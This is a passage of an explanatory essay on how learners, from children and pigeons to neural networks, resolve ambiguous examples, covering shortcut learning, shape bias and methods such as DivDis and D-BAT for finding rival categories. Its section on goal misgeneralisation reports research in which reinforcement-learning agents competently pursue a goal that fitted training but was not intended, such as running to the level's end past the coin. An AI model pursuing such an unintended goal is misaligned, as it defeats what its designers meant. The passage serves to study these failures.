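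Every Dalmatian is a dog, but red things and fruit only partly overlap. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss an experiment by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell (2002) in which the categories also partly overlap. People saw a solid thing made of an unfamiliar material and chose whether to call it "a blicket", which suggests a kind of object, or "some blicket", which suggests a material. They tended to choose "some blicket" for one irregular lump, but "a blicket" for several lumps with the same irregular shape. The lumps were also all made of the same material, so both meanings were still possible. But a material can take any shape, so the matching irregular shapes would be a coincidence if the word named the material.

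### Who chose the examples?

If people rely on an assumption about sampling, changing how the examples are chosen should change what they learn from the same objects. Xu and Tenenbaum describe another of their experiments, which tested this. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, she named only the first and offered the child a sticker for finding two more. Children picked objects much like the first to be sure of the sticker, so they ended up with nearly the same three labelled examples. But they could learn little from their own choices about how broadly the word applied. Children and adults generalised narrowly when the experimenter had chosen the examples, and more broadly when they had chosen the examples themselves.

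Even infants seem to take the source of the examples into account. In *Infants Consider Both the Sample and the Sampling Process in Inductive Generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), an experimenter took blue balls out of a transparent box and squeezed them to make them squeak, then gave each 15-month-old a yellow ball. If the box held mostly blue balls, the infants usually tried to make the yellow one squeak. Fewer did so if the box held mostly yellow balls, as though they thought the experimenter had picked out the blue ones for a reason.

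Teachers, however, do not usually choose examples at random. *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models a teacher who favours the examples that would make the learner most confident in the intended category. The learner in the model knows this and infers which category would have led such a teacher to choose these examples. In one of the paper's experiments, the category was a hidden rectangle on a screen, and teachers marked points to help somebody else find its edges. Teachers tended to mark opposite corners, and learners who knew that a teacher had chosen the points drew their rectangles close around them. Two points in the middle of the rectangle would have been equally correct examples, but they would have given the learner much less information about its edges.

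To apply the model to the fruit lesson, suppose for simplicity that the teacher can choose from four lessons, each with three positive examples. The table shows how strongly a learner would believe in each category after each lesson if it started from the same priors as before and only ruled out categories that don't fit the examples.

| Lesson | Fruit | Red object | Red fruit | Fruit-or-red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
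| Three red fruits | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Two red fruits and a banana | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Two red fruits and a brick | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| A red fruit, a banana and a brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A teacher who means fruit can use either of the first two lessons, but the one with the banana scores 0.96 and the one without it scores 0.45. If teachers choose lessons in proportion to these scores, this teacher will include the banana about 68% of the time. A teacher who means red object will include the brick equally often. A teacher who means red fruit can only show three red fruits. A learner who expects teachers to choose this way and sees three red fruits should therefore raise the probability of red fruit from 0.08 to about 0.22, and lower fruit and red object to 0.39 each.

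The teacher could take this cleverer learner into account, and the learner could allow for that in turn. Repeating this process raises the probability of red fruit only to about 0.24, compared with 0.88 under strong sampling. This is because three random draws from fruit would all be red only once in 64 attempts, whereas this teacher leaves out the banana about a third of the time when teaching fruit. But if the learner is sure that the teacher always picks the best lesson, three red fruits must mean that the category is red fruit.

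The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of inference in conversation. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975) he argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, in particular by giving as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires. Somebody who says "I ate some of the biscuits" implies that a few are left, because a cooperative speaker who had finished them would have said "all". In the same way, a learner who sees no banana among the examples infers that the teacher didn't mean "fruit", because a helpful teacher who did would have included one.

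A learner can reasonably infer "red fruit" from the missing banana only if the teacher had a banana and thought of using it. A teacher who has only strawberries, apples and cherries will show three red fruits whichever category she means. A teacher who is thinking only of fruit may also show three red ones without noticing their colour. In both cases, a learner who treats the missing banana as evidence may wrongly settle on red fruit. It would do better to keep its original priors and ask.

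The carrot should also make the learner suspicious, because a careful teacher would have chosen a more useful non-member. She could have used a banana or a brick if the category was red fruit, a brick if it was fruit, or a banana if it was red things. A teacher who chose a carrot as her one negative example probably didn't choose the positive ones very carefully either.

### What children expect before the first example

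A single example provides little evidence from coincidences, so the learner has to rely mostly on prior expectations. Developmental psychologists have found several that seem to guide children when they hear a new word. Xu and Tenenbaum describe experiments by Ellen Markman and her colleagues with three-year-olds. In one, the children heard a new word for a German shepherd and preferred to extend it to a poodle, which is the same kind of thing, rather than to a bone, which is only associated with dogs. In another, they took a new word to name a whole object and not one of its noticeable parts.

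The best-known expectation concerns shape. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, showed children a small wooden U called a "dax" and asked which other objects were also daxes. Even two-year-olds tended to choose objects with the same shape over those with the same size or texture, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. It is useful for learning words like "cup" and "chair", but not words like "red" or "wood".

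Researchers disagree about where the shape bias comes from. Linda Smith and her colleagues argued that children learn it from the words they already know, many of which name things that share a shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), they taught 17-month-olds the names of four invented categories, each with its own shape. After several weeks, the children applied new names to objects of the same shape, while untrained children of the same age did not. This is good evidence that experience can produce the bias, but it doesn't show whether children ordinarily learn it that way.

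Other psychologists think children care about kinds and use shape as a clue to them. Booth, Waxman and Huang (2005), in *Conceptual Information Permeates Word Learning in Infancy*, described the same simple objects to young children either as living creatures or as manufactured things. The description changed which features the children relied on, which is hard to explain if they simply match shapes. Cimpian and Markman (2005) argued in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* that the simple objects and forced choices in earlier tasks had produced much of children's preference for shape. Smith and Samuelson replied to both papers in 2006, defending the view that children learn where to direct their attention.

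In the fruit lesson, the two views lead to different predictions. A preference for kinds favours fruit over red object. A preference for shape may favour neither, because an apple and a cherry are round, a strawberry is nearly round, and a carrot is not. A young child could reasonably conclude that the category is "roundish things", which would include a green ball and exclude the banana. This category is not among the four in the original table. Since the teacher in the lesson sorts objects without naming them, expectations about words may not apply.

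### Two pigeons with the same training

Learners of the same species can also resolve the same ambiguity differently. In *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961), the psychologist George Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a lit disc. Pecking produced food when the disc showed a white triangle on a red background, but not when it showed a white circle on a green background. As with the red fruits and the carrot, the two properties always went together, so the pigeons could succeed by attending to the triangle, the red background or both.

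Once the pigeons had learned to peck at the right display, Reynolds showed them the triangle, the circle, the red light and the green light separately, without giving food. One pigeon pecked mainly at the triangle and hardly at all at the red light, while the other did the reverse.

Both birds had the same displays and rewards but learned different things, so the displays and rewards alone didn't determine what a pigeon learned. Pigeons presumably don't reason about why the experimenter chose a triangle, so the difference must have come from something else, such as an existing preference or a chance event early in training. With only two birds, the experiment can't show why they differed or how common each solution is. Both birds pecked at the right display as long as the triangle and the red background appeared together, so Reynolds could see what each had learned only by showing the parts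 separately.

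## Which category does a neural network settle on?

Reynolds separated the triangle from the red background to find out what his pigeons had learned. Researchers test artificial neural networks in much the same way. They train a network on examples in which two features always occur together, then test it on examples in which the features indicate different categories.

A neural network is a program whose answers depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts from random values and changes them in small steps until the answers fit the labels. When the examples are ambiguous, many parameter settings fit equally well but disagree about new cases. Sometimes a network relies on a feature that works for its training examples but isn't the one its designers had in mind, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, a network that recognises ducks by the water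 behind them may fail to recognise a duck in a car park.

### Training on the diagonal

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) designed an unusually clean version of the test. Three colours and three shapes give nine possible combinations, but the training images show only three of them: red squares labelled 1, green ellipses labelled 2, and blue triangles labelled 3. The network then labels the six combinations it has never seen. If it labels a red ellipse 1, it is following colour, and if it labels it 2, it is following shape.

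Each network gets one score for how often its answers agree with colour over the whole grid, and another for how often they agree with shape. A network that always answers by colour agrees with shape in only three of the nine cells, those on the diagonal, so it scores 100% for colour and 33% for shape. No network can score 100% on both, because colour and shape require different answers in the other six cells.

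Scimeca and colleagues trained three different types of network on small images of simple objects on a black background, with colour, size, shape and orientation all matched to the label. All three networks followed colour almost perfectly. Two scored about 33% on the other features, the score expected of a network that ignored them. The third, a ResNet (a common type of image network), also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers no longer matched colour to the label, the networks followed size instead. Ten runs from different random starting values gave much the same results.

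The researchers also used photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age always went together. The networks tended to classify by ethnicity first, then gender, then age, so a network meant to judge age could end up judging ethnicity. But none of these features fully accounted for the networks' perfect scores on the diagonal, which suggests that they also used something unlabelled in the photographs.

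### Why colour came first

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked at the parameters. Each possible setting of the parameters is like a point in a landscape, where the height is the error on the training images. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. All the settings that fit the diagonal images are on low ground, but some produce networks that follow colour and others produce networks that follow orientation. If the colour settings cover much more of the low ground, training will usually end at one of them.

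For comparison, the researchers trained orientation networks on the whole grid, with labels that only orientation could explain. The landscape around these networks was steeper and narrower than around the colour networks. They then shifted each network's parameters by a random amount and retrained it on the diagonal images. Colour networks went back to following colour even after large shifts, while orientation networks increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew. Finally, they traced a path of parameter settings from a colour network to an orientation network, along which the diagonal images still got the right labels. Along most of this path, the networks followed colour.

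Scimeca and colleagues think colour networks are so common because colour is a simpler feature. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Nobody can compute it in general, so the researchers instead counted the parameters a ResNet needed to learn each feature with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters failed to learn orientation this well.

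They connected these figures to earlier work on networks with randomly chosen parameters. The probability that such a network computes a particular function f is at most roughly

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a were 1, for example, adding 10 units of complexity would lower this limit about a thousandfold. The tendency of networks to learn simple functions is known as simplicity bias. It is also one explanation for why networks with huge numbers of parameters generalise well at all, so engineers wouldn't want to get rid of it completely.

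This is a plausible account of why colour won, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a simple function could still be rare, and it describes random parameters, not trained ones. The comparison also covers only four features, and the orders don't match exactly, since shape networks withstood larger shifts than size networks but the ResNet used size more than shape.

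### Networks that preferred shape

Four years earlier, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues had found the opposite preference in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They adapted the "dax" test of children's shape bias. Their network, Inception, had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They gave it two images with different names, such as a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo, and then a third image to name, such as a silver tuning fork. The third image got the name of whichever of the first two was closer to it in the network's internal representation.

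Inception chose the object with the same shape 68% of the time on photographs from Linda Smith's laboratory, which had used the objects to study children. On 30 sets of images from the web, it did so 97% of the time.

Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as a network's starting parameters. All 15 reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, and all favoured shape. But the strength of that preference on the laboratory photographs averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. It also rose and fell during training and had no clear relationship with accuracy, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the differences between the networks.

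The two experiments disagree mainly because the networks met the ambiguity during training in one and after training in the other. Scimeca and colleagues' networks started from random parameters and saw only images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Ritter and colleagues' networks had already learned from photographs in which colour and shape did not predict the label equally well. Cars, for example, come in many colours but have similar shapes, so a network that relied on colour would misclassify many of them. These networks faced an ambiguous choice only after this training, when their parameters no longer changed. Ritter and colleagues attribute the shape preference partly to the statistics of ImageNet and partly to the design of the network.

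The images probably mattered too. In the diagonal experiments, each object had a single flat colour but could appear anywhere in the image, which made colour unusually easy to detect. In a photograph, by contrast, an object's colour changes with the light. Because the networks, images and tests all differed, neither study can show how much each factor contributed. A more direct comparison would be to take a network already trained on ImageNet and train it further on the diagonal images.

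The two results suggest different outcomes for the fruit lesson. A network trained only on flat drawings of the teacher's four objects would probably learn something about redness, while one already trained on ImageNet might rely more on roundness. Ritter and colleagues warned that anyone using such a network to classify fruit should "proceed with caution", because colour is often more important than shape for telling fruits apart.

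### A yellow gem or a red line?

A program that acts can make the same kind of mistake about its goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward when it does well, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end.

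They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted its training but was not the intended one. This differs from simple incompetence, such as walking into a wall or getting lost. To make the distinction precise, they compared two explanations of the agent's path through the new environment: that it is pursuing some goal, or that it is just following a fixed set of responses. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does.

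In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line's position varied, so the mouse couldn't succeed just by learning where to go. The researchers then replaced the line with two objects, a red line and a yellow gem. The mouse went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. If the designers had wanted a mouse that collected lines, the mouse had learned the wrong goal, even though every reward during training was correct.

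Langosco and colleagues described this as generalising by colour rather than shape, which agrees with the results from the diagonal images. They also warned that other goals could fit an agent's behaviour. For instance, the agent in the coin game might have been looking for a tall wall, although their further tests favoured "move right" as its goal. They did not run similar tests on the mouse.

### Training the mouse a thousand times

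In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated what the mouse had learned, and first found some problems with the original experiment. The agent saw the screen shrunk to 64 pixels wide, and the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The mouse often couldn't have chosen the red line because it couldn't see it.

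They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and neither blocked the way to the other. The simpler maze also cut one agent's training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained on the yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the missing lines did not fully explain the original result.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which determined each agent's starting parameters and training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. The researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference, because an agent heading for one object will step on the other by accident in about a fifth of mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow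 gem to the red line, but several competent ones had no preference.

Then they changed the red line to green. If the agents had learned "yellow", this should have made no difference, since the gem was still the only yellow object. But many now preferred the line, while others still went to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue light at each point. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by checking only the red channel, or only the green channel, for something bright. The table shows which objects each kind of agent could see against a black background.

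| Choice | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | both | gem only |
| Green line or yellow gem | gem only | both |
| Red line or green line | red line only | green line only |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't detect the red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to choose by colour. When the line is green, the agent can detect both objects, and the line is identical in that channel to the yellow line from training. The agent may then go to the line and seem to choose by shape, though it could be following the same rule in both tests.

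The original mazes had patterned backgrounds with uneven amounts of red, green and blue, which might explain why the red line was less popular than the green one. To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents with plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between the two, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

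The channel explanation also predicts that the agents that prefer the green line to the red line will be the ones that prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since both preferences come from using the green channel. Differences in one preference statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both colour and shape.

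Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so only the red channel contained useful information. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. About half of them chose the gem, and the researchers say they can't explain this. Some agents may have learned to avoid anything bright in the green channel, perhaps because they treated it as a wall. The channel an agent uses seems to explain much of its preference, but not all of it.

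In the largest experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is bright in all three colour channels. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Among several other oddities, one agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. An engineer who trained a dozen agents would probably never see such cases, and couldn't tell from a single agent whether it was typical.

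Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained just over 1,000 agents in total. Their results are an example of what machine learning calls underspecification, in which several models fit the same data equally well but disagree on other inputs. Disagreement between trained networks can reveal that the examples are ambiguous. However, repeating the training with different random seeds can reveal only the categories that the networks actually learn.

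The experiment also shows the risk of listing candidate categories in advance. Langosco and colleagues set up a choice between "yellow" and "line", but many agents had apparently learned something closer to "bright in the green channel". The fruit lesson has a similar candidate, "dark in the green channel". If the colours are pure, it includes the strawberry, the apple and the cherry and excludes the yellow carrot. It also includes the brick and excludes the banana, so a teacher who labelled both to establish "red object" wouldn't notice the difference. A lump of coal would distinguish the two categories, but a teacher is unlikely to think of it, because all four of the original categories exclude coal.

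### Simple features and available features

Several researchers had already suggested that networks prefer features that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier experiments, including those in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Harshay Shah and colleagues, 2020), found that networks prefer features with a linear relationship to the label. A network can detect such a feature by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. A weighted sum can measure the total amount of red in an image, but it can't detect a triangle that could appear anywhere, because no single pixel consistently counts for or against one.

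Hermann and colleagues distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. They generated artificial data with a "core" feature that was right 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was right no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the network's input. They compared each network with the best possible statistical classifier for the same data, which also makes some use of the shortcut.

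When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, the networks relied on it considerably more than the best classifier did. Adding layers increased this bias. Networks that could only compute weighted sums showed little of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a simplified network with one such layer. Suppose a feature has size a, and its average value is μ for one label and −μ for the other, measured in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once it is more than 1.28 / 1.04 ≈ 1.23 times as large as the more reliable one. The rule shows which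 feature the network prefers, but not how strongly. The derivation assumes a very wide network and features that vary little within each label, and uses an approximation for the nonlinear units.

The effect also appeared in images. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, and a ResNet relied on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. When the researchers covered part of the background or removed its colour, the networks became better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings.

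This is good evidence that size and ease of extraction influence what a network learns, but availability is a less satisfactory explanation when nobody has measured it independently. Hermann and colleagues define it by its effect, as whatever makes a network use a feature more than the feature's predictivity would suggest. In the artificial data, they set the size of each feature beforehand, so they could test whether it mattered. With the bird photographs, they first inferred that the background was more available because they saw that networks relied on it. Saying that networks use colour more than shape because colour is more available may only restate the result.

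Availability also depends on how the input represents the world. Yellow is a combination of two channels in a standard digital image, but it would be a basic feature in an image from a camera that recorded hue directly. Goodman made much the same point about green and grue. When two features are equally available, as the red and green channels nearly are in a yellow line on a black background, the account gives no reason for a network to learn one instead of the other, and the result may depend on the random seed.

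### Do larger models still prefer colour?

Most of the networks in these experiments were small, and many were trained only on artificial images. Newer vision models learn from very large collections of images, often with captions. Recent tests suggest that these models usually give more weight to shape, although the tests have been less reliable than researchers once thought.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that ImageNet networks relied more on texture than on shape. They tested the networks with images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Their test became standard, but *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of its images are hard to recognise, even for people. People's identifications of the textures scored only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is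 perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual score also doesn't show how well a network recognises either feature, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer images, on which people's agreement about textures rose to 0.80. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a standard ResNet's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. They defend the new test partly by showing that its results match what they expected from different training methods, which is a weak argument if those expectations are wrong. The improved agreement between people is better evidence. On the new test, all the larger OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models they examined preferred shape to texture. The test did not compare shape with colour.

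Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, using three models that accept both images and text. For example, they told a model that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. This is the diagonal design with the examples given in a prompt. The models generally generalised by shape, though the strength of this preference varied with the model, the task, and whether the examples were images or descriptions.

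In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested five models on invented objects that the models could not have seen. They gave each object a made-up name, altered its picture in up to 20 steps, and asked whether the name still applied. Removing or adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the models' ratings most. Shifting the colour had almost no effect, except on one model. People were also most sensitive to changes in structure, but they stopped using the name much sooner. Halfway through the sequence, people on average rejected objects with missing parts or deformed shapes, while most models were neutral or still accepted them.

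Some of this acceptance may just be a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one model pairs of completely different objects, it agreed in 30% of cases that both could have the same name. That makes its acceptance of recoloured objects less informative, but it doesn't explain why changes to shape lowered the ratings.

These results are closer to those of Ritter and colleagues than to those from the diagonal images, probably for the same reason. The models had already learned from many photographs and words before they saw an ambiguous example. But Allen and colleagues, like Tür and colleagues, gave their examples in prompts, which don't change a model's parameters, so the experiments don't show which feature a large model would adopt if its developers trained it further on ambiguous images.

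Images can also contain writing, which gives these models another feature to follow. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in ink of a different colour. The models overwhelmingly followed the word rather than the ink colour. On more realistic pictures, such as a green stop sign, the older model CLIP followed the word when the text was prominent and the colour when a strongly coloured area stood out.

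## How can a learner find the rival categories?

A classifier trained on the fruit lesson returns one category. If that category is "red", the classifier will include the brick and exclude the banana, and its answers won't show that "fruit" fitted the teacher's examples equally well. Taylor and colleagues complained that neural networks are "notoriously overconfident", so a high confidence score doesn't mean that the training data ruled out rival categories.

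One way to find rival categories is to train several networks (an ensemble) and look for cases on which they disagree. This can work when chance decides which category each network learns, as it partly did for the agents in the yellow-line maze. But networks with the same strong bias will all learn the same category. On the diagonal images, networks with different random starting values nearly always classified by colour, so comparing them would have revealed very little.

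Such an ensemble can be confident about things it was not trained on. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of four networks on photographs of five kinds of object, then tested them on photographs from a different collection. The ensembles often gave one of the five kinds a probability above 90%.

Asking the teacher about the hardest cases doesn't necessarily help either. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines a tank classifier that has learned to detect brightness and shows its user random fields of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, who doesn't understand what is happening, answers "not tanks" each time, and the classifier concludes that only very bright pictures show tanks. Every answer is correct, but the classifier has only become more precise about the wrong category. It would need to have "tank" as a possible category before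 it could ask about a tank under cloud.

### A probability for every candidate

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for each category, so it has that inkling from the start. Under weak sampling, the fruit lesson leaves it unsure about the banana and the brick but certain about the raspberry and the spinach leaf, so it can tell which cases would decide between the categories.

A Bayesian neural network does something similar with its parameters. Taylor and colleagues describe a tank classifier with a variable L for how much the light level matters. If the training pictures don't determine L, the classifier automatically becomes uncertain about any picture whose label depends on L. They write that "the trick is having the right variables", and this is difficult in practice. A learner with a variable for colour but none for being a fruit would be confident that the category was "red", and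 its calculations would be correct given the variables it had.

A talk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* asks how wrong a learner's priors can be before this approach fails. Let P(f) be the true probability that a teacher means category f, and Q(f) the learner's prior for it. The talk assumes that for some number k and every category f,

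Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k.

This is called a "grain of truth" assumption. Suppose teachers mean red fruit 40% of the time and the learner's prior for it is 8%. If the ratio is no larger for any other category, k is 5. The learner will then give any sequence of correct labels at least a fifth of the probability that a learner with perfect priors would give it. Its total log loss will therefore be at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits higher, however long the lesson lasts.

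The assumption allows for quite bad priors, but not a prior of zero. If teachers sometimes mean a category that the learner can't represent, no value of k will work. The talk reports only initial results, and the assumption doesn't give engineers a way to include a category that nobody has thought of.

### Looking beyond the first category

Yudkowsky's Arbital article briefly suggests some ways to look for a category the learner has missed. It gives no algorithms, but the fruit lesson shows what each suggestion might do for a learner that has settled on "red".

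The learner could look for anything else that the positive examples share. The strawberry, the apple and the cherry are all edible, roundish and fruit. The carrot, a negative example, is also edible, which rules out "edible" but leaves "roundish" and "fruit". This search is difficult because three objects on one table share a great many properties, including being on that table.

Yudkowsky also suggests generating random instances of the learned category and checking whether a second program can distinguish them from the teacher's examples. Of the 25 red objects in the invented world, only 5 are fruit. Three random red objects would all be fruit only once in 125 attempts, so the second program should soon detect that the teacher's examples include an unusually high proportion of fruit. With so few examples, though, it might memorise them instead.

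Neither suggestion helps a learner that has settled on "red fruit". Random red fruits look much like the teacher's three examples, and being red and being a fruit are already part of the learned category. Both methods search for extra features that the examples share, so they can show that a category may be too broad, but not that one of its requirements may be unnecessary.

A third proposal is to block the category that the learner has already found, then retrain the learner. An engineer might convert all the pictures to grey, so that the learner can't use "red" and has to find another difference between the fruits and the carrot. If it finds "fruit", it can also construct the other two candidates, by requiring both properties for "red fruit" and either one for "fruit-or-red". But blocking a feature may not remove all the information about it. Pure red turns into a darker grey than pure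 yellow, so the learner might settle on "dark things", which is much the same category as "red".

### Two heads that must not match

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed learning the rival categories together. In their running example, photographs always show cows on grass and camels on sand. A network could label every photograph correctly by using either the animal or the background. A labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which of the two the labels refer to.

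Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several "heads", which are separate final layers that each give their own answer. It also needs a second collection of images in which animal and background don't always match. These images need no labels. Training minimises a total of three terms:

Σ fit(i) + λ₁ Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ balance(i)

The first term measures how badly each head i predicts the known labels, which keeps every head consistent with the examples. The second compares each pair of heads, i and j, on the unlabelled images. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

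MI(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often head i outputs a while head j outputs b. Overall, head i outputs a with frequency p(a), and head j outputs b with frequency p(b). The sum runs over all pairs of outputs, and the engineer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The world of 100 objects happens to suit this method perfectly, because being red and being a fruit are independent in it. A quarter of the objects are red, a fifth are fruit, and 5% (1/4 × 1/5) are both. The mutual information is therefore zero between a "red" head and a "fruit" head, and 0.81 bits between two "red" heads.

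A simpler-looking method, rewarding the heads for disagreeing, could leave both relying entirely on colour. A head could fit the teacher's labels and then disagree with the "red" head as much as possible by giving the opposite answer for every unlabelled object. Its category would be a relative of gruit, made up of red things that the teacher has shown and non-red things that the teacher hasn't. Mutual information would reveal this dependence. It would again be 0.81 bits, because the second head's answer can still be worked out from the first's.

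A head could also make its answers trivially independent of the other heads' answers by answering "no" to every unlabelled image. The balance term discourages this by penalising a head whose proportions of "yes" and "no" answers differ from those the engineer expects.

Independence is a questionable goal when one category contains another. Every red fruit is a fruit, so "red fruit" and "fruit" have a mutual information of 0.12 bits in the invented world, and the second term pushes the heads away from that pair. This does little harm if the heads learn "red" and "fruit", because the learner can combine them into "red fruit". But "tiger" and "animal" are nested too, and two independent categories might not combine to give both.

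### How well did DivDis work?

The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every mismatch from the labelled images, so that all waterbirds were on water and all landbirds on land. They then measured the network's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would score 50%.

An ordinary network scored 7.0%, so it was mostly classifying the backgrounds. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4%. With labels for 4 images from the mixed collection, it also did better than two methods that retrained an ordinary network using 128 such labels. DivDis had more information overall because it also trained on the unlabelled images, which those methods did not, but unlabelled images are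 usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

The results were weaker elsewhere. In one of four tests on photographs of celebrities, wavy hair always went with high cheekbones, and DivDis scored 67.1% against 71.9% for ordinary training. Another test joined four small pictures into one image, and all four matched the label. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with four heads, then checked how well the best head could use each picture alone. It scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, but DivDis barely found the hardest feature, photographs of objects, where the best head scored only 53.4%. Guessing would score 50%, and the upper bound was 68.7%.

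A medical test was closer to real use. Some chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of ranking a diseased image above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737. The improvement was small, and the researchers had to prepare the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because they already knew about the drains.

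### Training a second network to disagree

Pagliardini and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains one network in the usual way and then a second, which must fit the same labels but disagree with the first on unlabelled images. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty for agreeing on an image is

−log [p₁(yes) p₂(no) + p₁(no) p₂(yes)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to each answer. If both are nearly certain of the same answer, the bracket is close to 0 and the penalty is very large. If they are certain of opposite answers, the bracket is 1 and the penalty is 0.

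Suppose the first network has learned "red" and the unlabelled objects are bananas and bricks. It excludes the bananas and includes the bricks, so the second network must do the reverse while still accepting the strawberry and rejecting the carrot. The category "fruit" meets these requirements. Pagliardini and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two equally predictive features, provided the unlabelled data contain the features in new combinations.

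In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy on the test, and D-BAT reached 90.2%. D-BAT did almost as well when the unlabelled images showed different digits from the labelled ones. When the researchers joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% if the unlabelled photographs showed frogs, cats and other things. On ordinary photographs of household objects, with no false clue deliberately added, D-BAT hardly changed accuracy. These figures are for the better of the two networks, which the researchers picked using labelled validation data.

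D-BAT also made ensembles less confident about unfamiliar pictures. In the experiment with five kinds of object, the ensembles gave most of their answers a probability below 0.7, while their accuracy on familiar pictures dropped by less than a percentage point.

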